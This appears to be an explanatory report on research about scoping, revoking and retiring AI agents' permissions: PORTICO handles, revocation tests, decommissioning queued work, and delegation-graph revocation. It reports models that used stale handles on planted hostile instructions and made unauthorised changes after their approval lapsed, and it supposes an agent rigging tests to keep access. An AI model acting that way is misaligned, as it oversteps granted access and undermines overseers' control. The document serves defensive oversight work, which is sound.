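In the preprint's main example, a coding agent has to make a program pass on an optional time limit. The agent starts with permission to edit one source file and that file's tests. It then finds that the time limit also passes through a second file, which it can't open. The rest goes as follows:

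1. The agent asks for permission to read and edit the second file.
2. PORTICO finds a rule that allows this and issues a handle, a temporary reference that works only for that file and those operations.
3. The handle appears among the agent's tools on its next turn, and the agent uses it to edit the file.
4. PORTICO runs the second file's tests, and they pass.
5. PORTICO removes the handle before the agent's next turn.
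6. The agent tries the old handle again, and PORTICO refuses the call before it can change anything.

The agent may still have the file's name and contents in memory, but it can't open the file again without a new handle. It also requests access to some packaging notes, which are unrelated to the time limit. PORTICO denies this request because no rule covers the notes.

These rules come from a contract, a file that someone writes before the task starts. It lists the agent's starting permissions, the extra ones it may request, the events that end each extra permission, and prohibitions that always apply. In the example, the prohibitions cover the packaging notes and all network access. Whoever writes the contract must predict what the task will need, as Noyan's classifier did, but can make a permission available on request without granting it from the start.

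### Why the agent's word does not count

PORTICO ends a permission only after a trusted event, which may be a passing test that PORTICO itself ran, a signal from the software that manages the workflow, or an instruction from a logged-in person. If the agent writes that the subtask is complete, PORTICO records the statement but leaves the permission in place.

Accepting an agent's offer to give up access carries risks, even though less access is usually safer. The agent may be wrong about having finished, and would then lose a file it still needs. Hidden instructions could also sabotage the task by persuading the agent to declare it finished. Relying on the agent to say when it has finished is a bigger risk, because an agent that never says so would keep its access.

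The reliability of a trusted event depends on how independent it is of the agent. In the example, the agent can read the second file's tests but can't edit them. If it could, it might rewrite them to always fail so that it could keep the handle longer. It could also keep the handle longer by leaving the code broken, although the permission would still end when the workflow moved on.

The furniture shop's design has a similar weakness. Several of the support agent's roles end when a ticket closes, but the agent closes the tickets itself. A misled agent could leave a ticket open and keep reading that customer's record. The shop could instead end those roles when the email system logs the reply to the customer.

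### Violations and completed tasks

Santos-Grueiro ran most of the tests on Qwen3-Coder 30B, a small open model by 2026 standards. In 17 "lure" scenarios, the agent could easily reach a forbidden file or take a forbidden action. Another 37 coding tasks often needed files beyond the starting set, and 14 surrounded a legitimate task with hostile or misleading text. The agent attempted each of these five times.

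The tests compared PORTICO with three simpler set-ups: full access, a fixed allowlist that was the same for every task, and a sandbox that confined the agent to its working folder and blocked sensitive files and network access. They also included a reduced version of PORTICO that granted only the starting permissions.

| Set-up | Lure scenarios: runs with a violation | Tasks often needing extra files: runs completed | Tasks amid hostile text: runs with a violation |
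|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | 100% | 97% | 31% |
| Fixed allowlist | 82% | 97% | 30% |
| Sandbox | 86% | 97% | 30% |
| PORTICO without extra grants | 0% | 21% | 0% |
| PORTICO | 0% | 87% | 0% |

The allowlist and the sandbox did little against the lures because they allow or block an operation regardless of whether a particular use is justified. An agent that may read local files, for example, may also read the packaging notes. In one rerun, the permitted and forbidden actions used the same operation. The agent finished all 20 runs under each of the simpler set-ups, but took one forbidden action in every run. With PORTICO, it finished all 20 runs and took no forbidden actions.

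The middle column shows why an agent with few starting permissions needs a way to request more. Without extra grants, PORTICO prevented violations partly by stopping the agent from doing its work. With extra grants, the agent completed 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 of 185 for the allowlist.

In these tests, the same contract defined both what PORTICO should refuse and what the scorer counted as a violation. The zeros therefore show that PORTICO applied its contracts correctly, but not that the contracts were right. In a separate check, Santos-Grueiro changed the contract to allow access to the wrong notes, and the violation occurred.

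The high rates for the simpler set-ups don't describe ordinary work either. Santos-Grueiro designed the lure scenarios to tempt the agent. The 85 lure runs also amount to 17 cases, because repeated runs of one scenario are not independent evidence. In a further test on 14 tasks in real software projects such as Flask and Requests, the agent completed every task without a violation under every set-up, including full access.

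### What revocation adds

None of those comparisons isolates the effect of revocation, since PORTICO differs from an allowlist in several ways. Santos-Grueiro therefore built a second version of PORTICO that never revokes a permission. It starts with the same permissions and grants the same extra ones on the same turns.

In the first comparison, the agent borrowed a file, finished with it and later tried to read it again. PORTICO and a version without revocation each completed all ten runs and stayed within the contract. PORTICO refused all ten later reads, and the other version allowed them. Refusing these reads has only a modest practical benefit, because the agent had already read the file and might still have the contents in its context. A second read reveals something new only if the file has changed or the agent has lost track of its contents.

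A later write can do more harm. In six scripted cases, a program used a handle once and then tried to write with it after the subtask ended. PORTICO blocked all six writes, while the other version allowed them. The result was the same in six more scripted cases, which covered files, the data Git keeps about a project, and network connections.

These results largely follow from the design, since only a monitor that revokes handles should refuse them afterwards. Santos-Grueiro describes the scripted write test as a check that the software follows its own protocol. The test is useful for this, because plenty of security software fails such checks, but it can't measure how often a working agent would reuse an old permission.

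Another six cases give slightly more evidence about behaviour, because a live model chose the calls. After the subtask ended, Qwen3-Coder received a planted, hostile instruction to use the old handle again. In the version without revocation, it carried out the forbidden action all six times. Nobody tested whether it would misuse a leftover permission without such an instruction.

For the closure tests, Santos-Grueiro put the correct answers in separate scoring files that PORTICO never reads, which removes some of the circularity of the main tests. If PORTICO misread its contract and left a handle active, it would accept the late call, but the scoring file would still mark that call as forbidden. However, Santos-Grueiro designed the monitor, the tasks and the scoring files, so the files can't reveal a mistake about which access the work needed.

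The evidence from stronger models is limited. With PORTICO, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each completed three out of three tasks, and Gemini 3.5 Flash completed one. The scores were the same without revocation, and no model broke the contract in either version.

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether it helps to hide forbidden options from the agent. In this test, the agent saw a broad list of files and actions it could propose, but PORTICO's rules for carrying them out stayed in place. With the broad list, the agent made more forbidden proposals on four tasks (84 against 67) but fewer on eight others (39 against 48). PORTICO blocked them all, so the protection came from checking each call, not from hiding the options.

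That protection has two gaps. PORTICO controls only calls that pass through it, like the issuer in the elastic proposal. A permission may also end after PORTICO accepts a call but before the tool carries it out. PORTICO's guarantee assumes that the surrounding software either processes the end of the permission before letting the change through or checks the handle again immediately before the change.

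The follow-up tests a stricter version of that second check, in which the service verifies the permission in the same step that makes the change. Santos-Grueiro found that this added less than a millisecond on average to operations that took about 50 milliseconds. As Zhu and Wang (2026) explain in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (discussed in the next section), work that an agent has already handed to other services needs further measures.

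### The cost of closing too early

Revocation can also stop legitimate work. Supplementary runs on real software projects tested 42 combinations of task contract and model set-up. The agent succeeded in 31 with PORTICO and in all 42 with the version that never revoked permissions. These runs measure this loss more directly than the earlier comparison with the allowlist does.

Some contracts ended a permission too soon. Suppose the second file's tests pass and the agent loses its handle, but the first file's tests then fail because of a mistake in the second. The agent has a good reason to return to the second file, but the task fails if the contract provides no trusted way to reopen the permission or the agent doesn't think to ask. Santos-Grueiro recommends allowing a new grant after a trusted event, such as a person's approval or a new phase of the workflow, but never allowing one on the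 agent's word alone.

Losing about a quarter of the tasks is probably not typical. PORTICO completed all 14 real-project tasks described above, so the share of tasks lost depends heavily on the contract and the model. Still, a company that saw a quarter of its agents' tasks fail would probably switch revocation off.

Santos-Grueiro argues that people can see an unfinished task but not a leftover permission. This helps if someone is there to deal with the failure. But people also try to stop the failures they see, and the quickest way is to give the agent more access for longer. Surapani and colleagues warn that asking for authorisation too often leads to broad "remember my approval" grants. Closing permissions too early could therefore lead people to restore the standing access that closing them was meant to remove.

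The downside of ending a permission also depends on how the agent reacts to losing it. In the follow-up, five models worked on 18 tasks. The prompt allowed a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held, and partway through, the approval or one of those conditions changed. The table shows how often each model still completed the task by making an unauthorised change when no control outside the model stopped it.

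| Model | No notice of the change | Clear notice of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused some of the requests. Most of Qwen's violations after a "notice" happened because it sent the change before the notice could arrive. Telling the three strongest models that their permission had ended prevented almost all of their violations. A company should both revoke the permission and tell the agent, because an agent that knows why a call failed can look for an approved alternative.

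The follow-up includes an example of such an alternative. GPT, Fable and Sonnet fixed bugs in a real project and then tried to publish the result, without knowing that the owner had withdrawn permission to publish to the live version. The release service rejected the request. In 11 of 12 runs, the agent then published to a staging copy, for which it had separate permission. The instructions had named staging as the fallback, so the agents didn't have to work this out. A contract's author could include a fallback for each permission that might end early.

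### What a field trial would have to measure

A company can't yet tell whether revocation after each subtask is worth its cost, because the tests staged the attempts at reuse and nobody knows how often such attempts happen in ordinary work. Suppose a failed task costs a developer £20 in lost time. If revocation makes 11 tasks in 42 fail, it costs an average of about £5 per task. If a harmful stale write costs £5,000 to repair, revocation pays for itself only if it prevents at least one such write in about every thousand tasks. A company whose contracts cause fewer failures could justify revocation at a much lower rate of misuse.

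A field trial could give two groups of agents the same permissions on the same kinds of task and revoke them early in only one group. It would count how often agents in each group tried to use a permission after its subtask had ended, and how many of those attempts were harmful. Many would be harmless, like the return to the second file, so someone who had not written the contracts should judge which attempts were harmful. The trial should also record how long people spent unblocking tasks, and whether they loosened the contracts in response.

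Writing contracts may turn out to be the largest burden. Santos-Grueiro found that eight templates covered all the test tasks and reproduced 35 of 36 contract structures held back as a check. This suggests that people would not have to write each contract from scratch. But the preprint doesn't measure how long a contract takes to write or review, or whether two people would write the same one for the same task.

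Poor contracts also leave runs unfinished. Santos-Grueiro traced 35 of 80 incomplete runs to contracts that granted too little or gave the agent no way to ask for what it needed. Another 30 came from over-cautious blocking around hostile text, and 15 from the model itself.

The shop could write one contract and use it for thousands of similar tickets. A developer who gives her agent a different job every hour would have to adapt a template each time, and may well decide that one broad permission for the whole day is less trouble.

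## Decommissioning an agent whose work is still running

PORTICO can refuse an agent's next call, but it can't recall work that another service has already accepted. This matters most when an organisation permanently retires an agent. Suppose the furniture shop's support agent now sends jobs to a delivery agent, which ships goods from the warehouse and also works for a sales agent. On Wednesday afternoon, the shop receives a ticket about a table that arrived broken. The support agent reserves a new table in the warehouse system and puts a message in the delivery agent's queue, asking it to ship the table.

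At 17:00 the manager sees the support agent behaving oddly and shuts it down. She cancels its task and revokes its token, gets confirmation of both, and checks that its process has exited. At 17:20 the delivery agent reaches the support agent's message in its queue and ships the table. If the ticket came from a fraudster, the shop has sent out a free table 20 minutes after shutting down the agent that was deceived.

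Zhu and Wang begin their September 2026 preprint with a similar case. The manager's three observations were correct, but none concerned the queue. The queue accepted the message while the support agent's token was still valid, and the delivery agent ships goods under its own credential. Checking the support agent's token on every call would not have helped, because that agent made no further calls.

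### What can outlive an agent

Several kinds of work and access can survive the agent that created them:

- A sub-agent is a separate program, so it may keep running.
- A token that the agent obtained by exchanging its own may work until it expires.
- A scheduled job, such as a follow-up email due on Friday, starts at its set time.
- A webhook, which is a standing instruction for one service to call another when something happens, may start the agent again.
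- A reservation may still turn into a payment or a shipment.
- A queued message waits until some program handles it, and a failed job may retry for hours.

The usual signs of a successful shutdown each cover only part of this list.

| Signal | What it proves | What may still happen |
|---|---|---|
| A service confirms the cancellation | The service accepted or attempted the request | Sub-agents and jobs already passed on may continue |
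| The agent's process has exited | One program has stopped | Remote jobs, schedules and queues continue without it |
| The issuer confirms that it revoked the token | The issuer no longer honours that token | Derived tokens may work, and accepted jobs may not need one |
| One service reports no unfinished work | That service has nothing pending | A message may still be on its way there |

MCP and Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that lets agents pass tasks to each other, both treat cancellation as a request. They can't guarantee that the work will stop, because a remote service may already have passed the point where it can.

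Shutting an agent down can start new work. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, gives the example of a program that begins a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from an agent. The shop might have a watchdog like this that launches a backup copy of the support agent after five minutes without a signal. Lu advises disabling such triggers before stopping the agent.

### Refusing old authority at the point of effect

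Zhu and Wang propose a procedure for reaching what they call authorization quiescence. In this state, a retired permission can't cause any new effect at the services on an agreed list, and there is a record of every effect it caused while the shutdown was spreading. Each permission carries a version number. If the support agent works under version 7, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The issuer retires version 7 in a record that survives a crash, and stops issuing, extending or passing on anything under it. In the same step, the issuer fixes the list of services to check and the list of version 7 messages still in transit. Zhu and Wang call this step the cut.
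2. Each service starts refusing version 7 at the last point where it can still prevent the effect. For the warehouse system, this is just before a reservation becomes a shipment.
3. Each service gives a receipt for anything it accepted before it began refusing. If the cut comes at 17:00 and the warehouse system starts refusing at 17:05, a shipment at 17:03 counts as allowed but needs a receipt.
4. A coordinating program matches up the messages. Each one on the list must have exactly one recorded end: a listed service accepted it, a service refused it, or it expired.
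5. A verifier reports that the shutdown is finished, not finished or unknown.

The fourth step is necessary because two services can both correctly report no unfinished work while a message is still travelling between them. The coordinator matches messages by identifier because the totals sent and received would still match if one message were lost and another arrived twice.

If any job is known to be unfinished, the result is "not finished", even if other evidence is missing. If no job is known to be unfinished but some service hasn't provided its evidence, the result is "unknown", and waiting longer doesn't change it to "finished". A "finished" result doesn't show whether the customer got her table, and it doesn't undo the 17:03 shipment. Recalling that table is a separate job that needs its own permission.

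To test the design, Zhu and Wang ran a worker program that scheduled an effect, acknowledged a cancellation, and then attempted the effect anyway.

| What the test did besides cancelling | Late effects attempted | Late effects accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 2 |
| Made the cut | 1 | 1 |
| Made the cut, and the service refused old authority | 2 | 0 |
| The same, then restarted the system | 1 | 0 |
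| The same, with a second program that had loaded its records before the cut | 1 | 0 |

The cut alone failed because it only stops the issuer from granting more, so the service itself has to refuse requests. These seven attempts were among 17 cases, all of which had the outcome that Zhu and Wang had written down beforehand. In two of the others, a service provided too little evidence, and the verifier correctly returned "unknown". A separately written checker produced the same results for all 17 cases and rejected 44 records that the researchers had altered to hide a mistake.

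The tests ran locally, without a real queue, login server or warehouse system, and their "effects" were harmless entries in a file. They are good evidence that the software follows its design, but they can't show how often real shutdowns leave work behind or how hard it would be to add the refusals to existing products.

The design also assumes that the list of services is complete and that each service can list the jobs that depend on the old permission, refuse them at the right moment and produce receipts. Zhu and Wang prove that if a service can neither list its pending jobs nor refuse old ones, no outside verifier can tell whether a job is still waiting inside it, because the evidence looks the same either way. The cancellation features of MCP and A2A don't supply all the required evidence, so a company that tried the procedure today would probably get "unknown" for many of its outside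 services.

### Stopping the right agents

The shop also has to decide which other agents should stop. The manager has delegated work to the support agent (A) and the sales agent (B). Both delegate to the delivery agent (C), and only the support agent delegates to a translation agent (D).

```
manager --> A (support) --> C (delivery)
manager --> A (support) --> D (translation)
manager --> B (sales)   --> C (delivery)
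```

An obvious method is to withdraw the manager's delegation to A and stop everything below it. This stops A, C and D, so the sales agent's customers no longer get their furniture, even though nobody meant to withdraw the sales agent's permission.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose a more precise rule. An agent keeps its authority as long as at least one unbroken chain of delegation still leads to it from a trusted starting point, here the manager. Therefore

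**agents that lose authority = agents reachable before the withdrawal − agents reachable after it**

Before the withdrawal, chains lead to A, B, C and D. Afterwards they lead only to B and, through B, to C, so only A and D should stop.

| Delegation withdrawn | Agents still reachable | Agents that should stop | Agents that cutting the subtree stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager to A | B, C | A, D | A, C, D |
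| Manager to B | A, C, D | B | B, C |
| A to C | A, B, C, D | None | C |
| Both of the manager's delegations | None | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D |

For the withdrawals in the last row, the shop's software has to remove both delegations before it looks for surviving chains. If it works out each withdrawal separately from the original graph, the first removes A and D, the second removes B, and C survives with nobody authorising it. In random graphs that Liu and colleagues generated, handling simultaneous withdrawals separately missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

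The shop can also revoke too little access. If the translation agent belonged to an outside company, the shop would stop A but leave D running if it searched only its own systems. When the shop suspects an attack, leaving an agent with authority it should have lost is a worse mistake than interrupting legitimate work.

The researchers tested their rule on LangGraph, a common framework for building agents. They ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each, and in 13 of the 25 at least one agent took work from several others. When they replayed 1,960 withdrawals, cutting the subtree stopped exactly the right agents in 35.7% of the replays, and a search limited to one organisation did so in 49%. In the 320 replays where a shared agent still had another source of authority, VERA always kept that agent running, while the subtree method always stopped it.

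The 320 results follow from the definitions, so they mainly confirm that the software applies its rule correctly. The percentages depend on workflows the researchers set up themselves. The researchers also examined 28 outside applications built with LangGraph, in which 31 of 47 graphs had a step with more than one predecessor. Shared components therefore seem common, though the graphs show the order of steps and not who authorised whom.

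VERA's rule suits a shop where either agent may order a delivery. It would be wrong where both parties must approve, as with a refund that needs the support agent and a manager, because losing either approval should stop the work. VERA also leaves notification of withdrawals to other software.

VERA also doesn't settle what happens to the queued table delivery. The delivery agent keeps its authority through the sales agent, but the job came from the support agent. Zhu and Wang handle this by recording which permission each job depends on. A job can move to another permission only after a fresh check, and only if the job stays the same. If the sales agent may order deliveries for new purchases only, its permission doesn't cover a free replacement, and the warehouse system refuses the shipment. Without that check, the support agent's last orders could go through because the delivery agent still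 has authority from the sales agent.

### When to call a revocation complete

In the October 2026 experiment described earlier, half of the gateways let calls through after a receiver had stored the revocation. In the same paper, Liu, Yu and colleagues propose three conditions that must be met before an organisation calls a revocation complete. The issuer must have recorded it, every gateway on a fixed list must have confirmed that it now refuses the old permission, and an independent check must have found no forbidden effect during a fixed observation period.

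The monitoring program reports a revocation as complete within the agreed limits, only partly enforced, violated, or impossible to judge for lack of evidence. A violation stays on the record even if a gateway that hadn't replied confirms the revocation later, because the late confirmation doesn't undo changes an agent made to a file in the meantime. The program also doesn't allow anyone to change the list of gateways or close the observation period early, so nobody can get a better result by leaving out a gateway that hasn't replied.

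The researchers compared this rule with two shortcuts on eight test cases, only one of which was a complete revocation. The first shortcut, which counted a revocation as complete once the receiver had stored it, was wrong in seven cases. The second, which waited for every gateway to confirm, was wrong in five. In three of those, a forbidden effect had occurred, and in the other two, the observation period was still open or evidence about effects was missing. The full rule made no errors, but the researchers had designed the cases around it.

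In another test, the login server treated a message as delivered once the receiver had acknowledged it, so later requests did not return it. An organisation should therefore resend a revocation whenever a gateway's confirmation is missing, whatever the delivery status.

Sending the message by a second route reduces outdated calls but increases message traffic. In a simulation of 1,000 gateways with a fifth of the direct messages blocked, combining direct messages with an independent repair route let through about 0.9 outdated calls per gateway, compared with about 51 for gateways that regularly checked a log. The repair route used eight messages per gateway instead of six, and when half of the direct messages failed, it exceeded the researchers' limit on message traffic.

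An observation period can miss work that an agent scheduled for later. Even if the operator sees no activity for an hour, an email may still be scheduled for Friday. The operator has to find and disable such jobs directly, or keep watching until their scheduled times have passed.

Zhu and Wang also describe Moon Lee's *From Revocation to Closure*, a 2026 technical note on decommissioning that treats the evidence as a separate problem. The note groups the evidence under authority, execution, commitment and operational state, and gives a way to check it against a written specification. The shop can use such a check to judge whether its shutdown record is adequate, but it still has to carry out the shutdown itself.

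### A procedure for the support agent

All of these designs are prototypes or proposals without evidence from working organisations. Lu wrote about environments for testing AI systems, not customer support, and reports no trials of the shutdown design. The procedure below combines the sources' ideas and is untested as a whole, though most of its steps take little effort and would be sensible even if the formal systems were never adopted.

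1. List the agent's unfinished work. The shop should take this from the services' own records of jobs, schedules, webhooks, reservations and tokens. The agent's memory may supply leads, but a misled agent could leave things out.
2. Arrange cover, then disable the triggers. Staff or a new agent start taking tickets under their own permission, much as a plant needs another way to run a process before it removes a controller. The shop then switches off the watchdog and the webhook that starts the agent.
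3. Block the account, revoke the agent's tokens and any derived from them, and stop its process. The shop should then repeat the first step, because the agent may have started more work since the first list.
4. Work out which other agents lose their authority. Here the translation agent stops and the delivery agent continues.
5. Have every service refuse the old permission at the point of effect, and collect a confirmation from each service.
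6. Settle every job on the list. The service refuses it, it expires, the shop records it as already done, or a member of staff approves it again. If the broken table is genuine, the customer gets her replacement this way.
7. Test the result. Someone other than the agent's developer tries an old token and a harmless old job at each service, then watches for late effects until the longest retry period has passed.
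8. Record each service as finished, not finished or unknown.
9. Remove what remains of the agent once nothing on the list is open.

At 17:30 the shop's record might look like this:

| Where the work is | What the shop did | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticketing system | Removed the webhook | A test ticket starts nothing | Finished |
| Email system | Cancelled Friday's message and blocked the agent | The list of scheduled emails is empty, and a test call fails | Finished |
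| Warehouse system | Refused the agent's old jobs from 17:05 | Every queued job has a recorded end, including one shipment at 17:03 | Finished |
| Translation agent | Stopped renewing its token, which lasts until 18:00 | The token still works | Not finished |
| Outside courier | Asked the firm to cancel a collection | No reply | Unknown |

The overall result is "not finished" until 18:00. If the translation agent's token then fails and the courier still hasn't answered, it becomes "unknown".

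Some of the agent's commitments won't appear in any service's list of jobs. If the agent told a customer by email that a new table would arrive on Thursday, someone has to keep the promise or withdraw it. The shop can find recent promises in the agent's sent messages, which is a good reason not to delete its mailbox too early.

In an emergency, such as when the agent is sending customer data to an outsider, the manager should immediately block its account and have the services refuse its calls, then make the list. The watchdog matters less here because a backup copy under the same blocked identity can't do much. However, a trigger that runs under another identity could still cause harm. Lu likewise writes that checking should follow an urgent shutdown, not delay it.

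In the last step, the shop should remove the agent's identity from its central login system and notify every partner service that recognised it, keeping only the registry entry as a record. South warns that revoking access alone may leave an identity's registration and its trusted links to other services in place, and calls this a dormant threat. *Decommission*, a page of the Australian government's AI technical standard, also requires agencies to remove or repurpose the agent's data, memory, tools, logs and other resources. The shop should leave the logs until last, because it needs them to explain any late effects.

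### Services that cannot confirm

The courier in the example can't list its pending jobs or say whether it will refuse them. The shop can reduce this uncertainty in several ways, and which of them works depends on whether the courier has already accepted the job.

The shop can stop new calls on its own, either by replacing its courier key or by blocking the agent in the proxy that holds the key. If the sales agent shares that key, blocking one agent is less disruptive than replacing the key. Neither measure cancels a collection that the courier has already booked.

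To mark a booked collection as finished, the shop needs the courier's help or a time limit that the courier enforces. If the contract says that unconfirmed bookings lapse after 14 days, the shop can mark the job as finished on the fifteenth day. But if the courier can hold a booking for a month, two weeks without activity doesn't show that the booking has lapsed. The shop might also be able to make the job harmless, for example by telling the warehouse not to hand the goods over.

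If none of this works, the shop should record the job's status as "unknown", with a named person and a date for the next check. The agent's account should stay blocked in the meantime. How much effort to put into finding out depends on the worst thing the job could do. A stray collection would waste only a van trip, so the shop can reasonably retire the agent and accept the risk. A pending bank transfer to a new account justifies phoning the bank until someone confirms that the transfer has stopped.

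Much of this uncertainty comes from decisions made long before retirement. Lu recommends recording all the work an agent starts or delegates, and the permission it used, where the agent can't change the record. Without such records, the shop may have to interrupt unrelated work to be sure of stopping the right jobs. The shop could also refuse to connect an agent to any service that can't list and cancel the agent's jobs, or allow the connection only for actions it could accept leaving running.
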